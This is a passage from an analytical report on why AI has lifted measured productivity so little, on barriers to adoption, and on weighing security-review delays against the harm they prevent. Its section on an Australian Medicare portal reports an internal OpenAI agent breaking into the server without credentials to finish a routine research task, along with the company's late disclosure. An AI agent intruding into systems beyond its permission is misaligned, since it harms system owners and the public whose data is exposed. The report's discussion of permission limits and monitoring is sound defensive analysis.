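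They also asked directly about output per worker, and the answers were much higher, at 1.8 per cent for 2025 and 3.0 per cent for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues compare this gap with the "productivity paradox" of the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They think AI has already made work faster and better, but that the revenue will come later.

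They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026 in every sector, as if revenue lagged by a year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so the match shows only that their answers are consistent. The executives may overrate the tools, or faster work may bring in no extra revenue, just as the invented bank cannot assess more loan applications than it receives.

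The averages also do not show how few firms gained anything. The internet appendix by Baslandze and colleagues shows that at least three-quarters of firms had no implied gain in 2025, and that the median firm expected none in 2026. The main paper gives "median" gains for 2026 of 1.62 per cent at small firms and 2.41 per cent at large ones, but these appear to be averages, because weighting them by the number of small and large firms gives the overall average of 1.8 per cent.

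| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | US, UK, Germany, Australia | US |
| Average past gain | 0.29% over three years | 0.6% in 2025 alone |
| Firms with no past gain | About 89% | At least 75% |
| Average expected gain | 1.4% over three years (US: 2.3%) | 1.8% in 2026 alone |
| What executives estimated | Effect on the volume of sales per employee | Effects on revenue and on employment, separately |

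The surveys' questions probably account for much of the difference. The finance executives considered AI's effect on 11 outcomes, including decision speed and customer satisfaction, and the long list may have helped them recall more benefits. Executives who chose to answer a survey about AI may also have had more to report. Geography does not explain the difference, because the American firms in the four-country survey also reported no more than 0.29 per cent. Firm size does not explain it either, because Baslandze and colleagues get the same 0.6 per cent when they weight their sample to match the economy. Most firms in both surveys could not identify any gain.

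### Why firms do not use AI

If approval, provisioning and cost were holding firms back, we might expect executives to mention them. In official surveys, the firms asked about barriers are mostly those that do not use AI. The US Census Bureau asked about barriers between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers for North Carolina, where the overall rate of AI use is close to the national rate.

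| Reason for not using AI | North Carolina firms with no plans to use it | EU firms that had considered it | US firms that had not invested in 2025 | Large US firms that had not invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable or not useful | 63% | 18% | 21% | 10% |
| Lack of skills or training | 6% | 70% | 36% | 32% |
| Privacy, security or data protection | 22% | 53% | 36% | 32% |
| Unclear legal consequences | – | 54% | – | – |
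| Cost | 7% | – | 18% | 26% |

The EU column comes from Eurostat data for 2025 published by the AI Council at BCCI, and the last two columns come from the survey by Baslandze and colleagues. A dash means there is no matching figure.

The European answers look very different from North Carolina's mainly because Eurostat asked only firms that had considered using AI, which were 11.1 per cent of firms with ten or more staff. Another 20 per cent already used it, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). If the two groups do not overlap, more than two-thirds of European firms had never considered AI, and many of them would presumably have told the Census Bureau that it did not apply to them. Firms that seriously consider AI are much more likely to encounter problems with skills, privacy and the law.

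Canadian firms answered more like those in North Carolina. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026) analyses 314 responses to a Bank of Canada survey in December 2025. Most firms with no plans to use AI said it was not useful to them. The next most common reasons were a lack of skilled staff and incompatible systems, ahead of cost and regulation. Fewer than 100 firms had no plans to use AI, and many of those had under 20 employees, so the order of the less common reasons is uncertain.

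Cost is never the leading reason cited. In the Eurostat figures for large firms given earlier, it was about half as common as lack of expertise. Large American firms cited it more often, at 26 per cent, but the percentages for that group are consistent with a sample of only 31 firms. The American firms most often cited the immaturity of the technology (48 per cent), followed by uncertainty about what it can do (39 per cent).

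People often blame regulation for slow AI adoption in Europe. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that scarce capital and skills matter more than the AI Act. Firms in the Eurostat survey most often cited a lack of skills, as this argument predicts, but more than half of those that had considered AI also cited unclear legal consequences, which is hard to dismiss as lobbying.

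Answers from non-users are weak evidence about what slows firms that already use AI. Non-users are also smaller on average. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 17 to 20 per cent overall. IT and security leaders give a very different impression from non-users, with 83 per cent of those in the EMA survey saying reviews had delayed AI projects.

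The Census figure of about 18 per cent for American firms is also far below the 78 per cent in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from how firms are weighted. The Census figure counts every firm equally, while the 78 per cent gives more weight to firms with more staff. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure to 32 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. TechInformed reports that the Federal Reserve attributes the differences between such surveys partly to question wording, how much use counts as adoption, and what the respondent knows. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census questions, only around a tenth of those asked.

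### How much better access could add

The three obstacles could reduce productivity by keeping firms from using AI at all. In North Carolina, 56 per cent of businesses had no plans to use it. Of these, 22 per cent mentioned privacy or security and 7 per cent mentioned cost, or about 12 and 4 per cent of all businesses. If no business gave both reasons, and all those that gave one would otherwise have adopted AI, another 16 per cent of businesses would use it. If each gained the 0.42 per cent estimated above for firms that use AI, average productivity would rise by only 0.07 per cent.

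The obstacles could have a larger effect inside firms that already have AI. In the Copilot trial at 66 firms, staff with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 3.3 per cent of a 40-hour week. If everyone saved that much time and firms turned all of it into sales, sales per employee would rise by roughly 3.3 per cent. German executives reported a gain of at most 0.3 per cent, a shortfall of about three percentage points.

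Only 38 per cent of German workers had an employer that offered an AI tool, according to the Bitkom survey cited earlier. If the other 62 per cent would benefit as much as those who have one, giving everyone access would raise the gain from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.38) and close a sixth of the shortfall. This estimate of what access alone would add is generous, because the 62 per cent includes cooks and drivers, and many of their employers have never wanted such a tool.

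However, workers who have a tool may also face limits on data, missing connections to company systems and spending caps. If lifting those limits doubled what each user gained, full access would bring the total to about 1.6 per cent, and the three obstacles would account for a little over 40 per cent of the shortfall. Nobody has measured whether the gain would double, but even if it did, more than half of the shortfall would remain, because most of the time workers saved would still not have led to sales.

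How extensively firms use AI is therefore more informative than how many have a subscription. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 per cent of American firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Firms that used it more widely also performed better commercially, though successful firms may have more money and staff for experiments. Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) attributes the small effect on national productivity mostly to such light use. But light use could result from strict rules, a lack of good ideas or tools that do not help much, so it does not show how much the obstacles matter.

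### Slow reorganisation and the J-curve

One explanation is that firms must reorganise their work before a new technology pays off, and the reorganisation makes productivity look worse at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out this theory, called the productivity J-curve, in a 2021 paper that Baslandze and colleagues cite.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $20 million a year. Five of them spend a year redesigning how it handles orders, and sales fall to $19 million. Measured productivity, here sales per employee, drops by 5 per cent, although the five have built something valuable that the accounts do not record. The new system later lets the 100 employees sell $22 million, which raises measured productivity to 10 per cent above its starting level. The measure understates the firm's progress while it invests and overstates it afterwards, which produces a J-shaped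 curve.

Some evidence suggests that earlier changes make AI easier to adopt. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) compares American firms that faced different levels of pressure to offer remote work during the pandemic because rivals for the same workers offered it. Firms whose share of jobs advertised as remote was 10 percentage points higher in 2021 and 2022 later had a share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI that was 0.4 percentage points higher. Schubert suggests that remote work led firms to invest in digital systems and technical staff that they could reuse for AI. However, the study measures hiring and does not show that these firms became more productive.

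The current figures fit the general idea of slow change better than they fit the J-curve. A firm in the dip should be spending heavily on reorganisation, but the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that most AI-using businesses in the state had made no operational changes to support AI. Baslandze and colleagues also found that spending was small, although their figures may leave out staff time spent learning and experimenting. Executives in both surveys reported slight gains on average, with no sign of the dip. Many firms may not yet have started the reorganisation that would eventually pay off.

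### Limited usefulness

AI may also be less useful to most firms than its performance on tests suggests. Economists' estimates of its potential vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. They also cite Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who think generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for a decade.

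Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the saving it brings there. If AI helps with tasks that account for 5 per cent of all costs and makes them 15 per cent cheaper, the gain is 0.75 per cent. The share and the saving both rise as models improve, so a low estimate based on chatbots may not hold for agents. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks it is too early for the effects of agents such as Claude Code to appear in the statistics. The two executive surveys finished in January 2026, so they don't cover the effects of models released since then.

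### Gains that the figures miss

Better work does not always raise sales. If a bank's analysts use a model to catch more omitted debts, the bank may avoid losses years later, but the improvement would not appear in either survey today. Executives may also not know how much their staff use AI. In North Carolina, 23 per cent of businesses reported that employees used AI for work tasks, while 19 per cent reported using it in a business function.

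Customers may receive some of the gain through lower prices. A translation agency that uses AI to translate 10 per cent more documents might have to cut its prices by 10 per cent to keep its customers. Its revenue would then fall by 1 per cent, and if it kept the same staff, the method of Baslandze and colleagues would show a productivity loss. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the volume of sales, so executives who followed the wording would have reported a gain. Since their survey shows the smaller average effect of the two studies, falling prices are unlikely to explain most of the missing productivity.

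Higher pay could not explain it either. A firm's sales per employee would still rise even if it gave the whole gain to its workers and its profits stayed flat. The finance executives also saw almost no change in labour cost per worker from AI in 2025, and the Danish payroll records showed no effect on pay.

The surveys could also overstate the benefit to the whole economy. Baslandze and colleagues found that, in 2025, firms that rated either developing products or reaching and serving customers as a very important aim of using AI had implied productivity growth about 0.8 percentage points higher than other firms investing in AI. The aim of cutting costs made no clear difference. A shop that uses AI to write better advertisements may sell more only because a rival sells less. Its finance chief would report a gain from AI, but the rival's would probably not attribute its loss to AI.

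### How long the obstacles will last

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's economic effects will take decades because they depend on how fast people, organisations and institutions change, however quickly the models improve. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since firms and regulators there have good reason to ask for evidence first.

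In 1990 the economist Paul David compared the spread of computers with that of electricity. Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which saved little. Productivity rose strongly only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. That was in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

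Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a much shorter delay. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that some large companies will take years to adopt AI but thinks this will only delay its effects. He argues that start-ups will make adoption easier for slow companies or, if that fails, take their customers. Anthropic sells AI, so Amodei benefits if executives fear being left behind, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

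Adoption has been quick. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year, according to Yotzov and colleagues, and the share of EU firms rose from 8 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to Eurostat. Unlike electric motors, AI can be rented. Baslandze and colleagues, summarising their findings in *AI, productivity, and work*, describe most adopters as renting it from the technology companies that build the data centres. A firm can therefore start without rebuilding anything. But renting AI does not change how a firm approves loans, and in David's account of electric motors it was the redesign that took so long.

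Competition will probably work faster in some industries than in others. A new marketing agency built around AI can take clients from an old one within months. A new bank needs a licence and deposits, and its supervisors will also ask about its models. If established banks are all equally slow to adopt AI, none of them loses customers by waiting. Start-ups that help large companies adopt AI also have to pass those companies' security reviews. The practitioner quoted earlier estimates that these take four or five months for a simple product from a new supplier.

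The executive surveys are poorly suited to detecting the competition Amodei describes, because they cover existing firms. If start-ups took those firms' customers, the surveys would record the lost sales but miss the start-ups' growth. The surveys can still be used to test the idea that revenue follows a year behind. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year, and finance chiefs will soon be able to compare their forecast of 1.8 per cent for 2026 with the actual figure. If that figure is again closer to 0.6 per cent, a one-year delay will no longer explain the gap.

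## Weighing the cost of delay against the harm avoided

A security review costs something even if it finds nothing wrong, because staff work without the model until it ends. A delay is worth having if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the realised gain it postpones:

reduction in the chance of a loss × size of the loss > monthly gain × months of delay

The reduction in harm lasts as long as the organisation uses the model. Some of the benefit missed during the delay is lost for good, because staff cannot get back the hours they spent working the old way.

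### A worked example

All the inputs here are invented. An employer has 10,000 staff, of whom 60 per cent would use a new AI tool. Each user would save two hours a week, an hour of work costs $60, and half the saved time would turn into useful output. With 4.3 weeks in a month, the employer gains:

10,000 × 0.6 × 2 × 4.3 × $60 × 0.5 ≈ $1.55 million a month

A three-month review costs about $4.6 million, before counting licence fees and tokens. If the employer mainly fears a data leak that would cost $50 million, the review has to cut the chance of that leak by about 9 percentage points to be worth the wait, for example from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

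The assumed time saving, an average of 1.2 hours a week per employee, is realistic because it is close to the 1.3 hours a week that licence holders saved on email in the Copilot trial at 66 firms. The assumption that half of this time becomes output is much less certain. It implies a gain of 1.5 per cent of a 40-hour week, while the four-country survey of executives suggests a gain of about 0.42 per cent at firms that use AI.

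| Change to the example | Gain postponed by three months | Cut in the chance of a loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $4.6 million | 9.3 points |
| Licences and tokens cost $150 per user a month | $1.9 million | 3.9 points |
| Gain is 0.42 per cent, as executives report | $1.3 million | 2.6 points |
| A tenth of the saved time becomes output | $0.9 million | 1.9 points |
| Staff already have a model that saves 1.8 of the two hours | $0.5 million | 0.9 points |
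| The leak would cost $500 million | $4.6 million | 0.9 points |
| The leak would cost $5 million | $4.6 million | 93 points |

Halving any one of the take-up, the hours saved or the review's length halves the required cut. The fifth row resembles the situation at the invented bank, whose analysts have Opus 4.8 while they wait for Fable 5.2. Delay costs much less when staff are waiting for an upgrade than when they have no model at all. In the last row, even a review that removed nearly all the risk would barely justify a three-month delay.

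The same calculation applies to each extra week. A week of delay costs this employer $360,000, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a $50 million loss by at least 0.72 percentage points. Reviewers may well achieve that in the first week by finding out which records an agent can open, but a week spent waiting for a committee to meet does not reduce the risk.

The reduction is the hardest figure to estimate, but an organisation can start from its own records of past reviews. Suppose one review in 50 finds a serious fault that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and one such fault in ten would have led to the $50 million loss. The average review then cuts the chance of that loss by 0.2 percentage points. That is worth $100,000, which is less than the cost of a day and a half of delay. A reviewer who thinks this undervalues the review can say which of the two fractions is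 too low.

The employer should also count the cost of any permanent restrictions the review imposes, which people tend to notice less than a queue. A rule that reduces the tool's benefit by a tenth costs about $155,000 a month, so after 30 months it has cost as much as the original three-month wait, though it may still be a good rule.

Some losses deserve more weight than they get in this calculation. If a hospital leaks medical records, the patients bear much of the harm, so a hospital that counted only its own fines and legal fees would do too little security review. A loss that would bankrupt the organisation also matters more than its average cost suggests, because the organisation would not survive to benefit from later risks that paid off.

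### Unapproved use during the wait

The example assumes that nobody uses AI until the review ends. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 6,000 likely users already use outside tools and save just as much time. The review then postpones only the other 4,000 users' gains, which total $3.1 million.

Those 2,000 people may also be putting company data into tools without a suitable contract. If this creates a 0.5 per cent chance each month of the same $50 million loss, a three-month delay adds $750,000 in expected losses. This brings the total cost of the delay to about $3.85 million, so the review must cut the later risk by 7.7 percentage points, instead of 9.3, to justify the delay. Overall, unapproved use makes waiting cheaper in this case, but it would make waiting more expensive if the monthly chance of a loss were above about 1 per cent.

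This calculation should count only the risk that would end once the approved tool is available. Developers at Dinoco, the car maker described earlier, kept using ChatGPT even though the company supplied Copilot. If most of the 2,000 would do the same, finishing the review sooner would remove little of the risk.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

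The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or login details.

A customer's pre-approval review could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the agent itself. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, would have been just as exposed even if it had banned every OpenAI product from its offices. A security test of the portal might have found the weakness, and OpenAI could have kept the agent off the open internet.

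The case is still useful to organisations that run their own agents. The agent broke into a system to complete a harmless task, so reviewers have reason to restrict which sites an agent can reach, even when its instructions are routine, and they can do so in days.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, but the company told Services Australia only on September 10, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. A customer can negotiate a contract that sets a deadline for such notices and names the person who must receive them. People with no contract depend on the law, and the Australian government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

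### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, is a better argument for review because the attackers used one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed the malware and gave him a new computer and login details, but by then the attackers knew who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews with a fake company. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

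On October 20 the attackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the AI tool was the only new element of the hack. The other steps relied on familiar weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his description agrees with the incident report.

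A review of the AI tool might have blocked or slowed the step on October 20. Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some staff permissions during this year's AI push and would tighten them again, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that Yi He said only that the theft might be linked to these permissions, and that Binance had not yet established the final technical cause.

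A short review of the tool's permissions, covering which computers it could reach and what a thief could do with an engineer's login, might have led reviewers to narrow its access. It would not have prevented the fake interview or the theft of credentials, and attackers who already controlled an engineer's computer might have found another route. A long review of the model supplier's contract would not have helped.

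Token issuers had frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds by early November. Even if Binance recovers all of that, it will lose about $3.45 billion, because it promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover customers' losses. A review that cut the chance of such a loss by 0.2 percentage points, as in the worked example, would be worth $6.9 million, enough to justify more than three months' delay for the hypothetical employer. But few organisations hold billions of dollars that a thief can move in minutes, and the largest theft of the year does not show how often AI tools lead to theft.

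Other precautions can be less disruptive than delay. Segal recommends running code from strangers only on a disposable virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software. This would probably have contained the malicious coding test without holding up any AI project. He also advises companies to promise not to punish job hunters who report a mistake, because an engineer who reports a suspected fake interview has to admit to looking for another job.

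### Opening the tool for low-risk data first

An organisation can let staff start with public and routine material while reviewers examine the use of customer records. If 40 per cent of the gain in the worked example comes from low-risk work, and reviewers can clear that work in a week, the cost of a three-month review falls from $4.6 million to $2.9 million. Sensitive data still gets the full review, so the protection remains the same if staff keep that data out of the early work.

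Some staff will break that rule. A technical filter can catch obvious items such as card numbers, and a mistake does less damage under a company contract than in a personal chatbot account. JPMorganChase opened LLM Suite in a similar order, but its published figures do not show whether the staged launch prevented any leaks.

### Time limits

Deadlines help most when requests sit waiting, as they did between committee meetings at FinCo, the financial firm described earlier. If deadlines removed such waits and cut the invented employer's review from 13 weeks to eight, they would save about $1.8 million. Combined with early access for low-risk work, they would reduce the cost of the review to about $1.9 million.

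The organisation has to decide what happens when a review misses its deadline. Automatic approval is reasonable for a tool that summarises public reports, but for an agent with access to payments it would reward anyone who submitted a confusing form. Overdue requests for such agents should go to a named senior manager, who can approve the request, refuse it or extend the review, and has to give a reason. Reviewers under pressure may also refuse requests they have not had time to read, so managers should monitor the refusal rate as well as the average review time.

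The closest measured result is still the MIT finding, cited earlier, on light company policies. It concerns the speed of decisions, and faster decisions may be less safe.

### Reusing earlier approvals

Reviewers who have already examined a supplier's audits and contract need not do so again for each request. *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 47.4 per cent of the IT and security leaders in the EMA survey named lower manual audit and compliance costs as the most valuable result of better AI security and governance. This shows demand for less repetition, but it does not measure the time saved by reusing earlier reviews.

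US federal agencies already reuse one another's FedRAMP files. The practitioner quoted earlier estimates that reuse cuts the wait for companies from months to days. If that is even roughly right, reuse shortens the wait more than any of the other methods.

Organisations can rely too heavily on earlier approvals. Fable 5.2 came with retention terms that Opus 4.8 did not have, although both were available through the same cloud service. An approval of the supplier's data centres remains useful until the audit expires, but reviewers should recheck the terms, the data and the permissions whenever any of them changes. An internal tool such as Binance's may have no new supplier to examine, so a review procedure built around suppliers could miss it.

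### Monitoring after release

Monitoring lets an organisation release a tool sooner and correct problems as they appear. It works best when harm builds up slowly and somebody can reverse it. If a model sometimes omits a debt from a loan summary, the bank can check a sample every week and reopen the affected files before it lends.

Monitoring may not detect theft or a data leak in time to prevent the harm. Binance's attackers emptied the first five wallets in four minutes, too fast for a person to investigate an alert. Monitoring had a better chance of catching them in the nine days after they used the AI tool to reach the two developers. Even early detection may not be enough, because Binance had caught the first infection months earlier. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past agent runs, almost two months later.

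Monitoring alone is no longer prudent for many organisations. Lagonsin reports that 69 per cent of EMA's respondents run agents that can write to databases or trigger other software. Respondents' most common worry, cited by 62.5 per cent, was that an agent would leak data through its own actions.

An organisation can make monitoring more useful by limiting what an agent can do before anyone notices a fault. It might start the agent with the narrow, read-only access described earlier, have software stop it after an unusual number of requests, and let it change records only after several weeks of clean logs. Staff get part of the benefit immediately, and reviewers can decide on the next permission using evidence from real use, which they could not have obtained by waiting.
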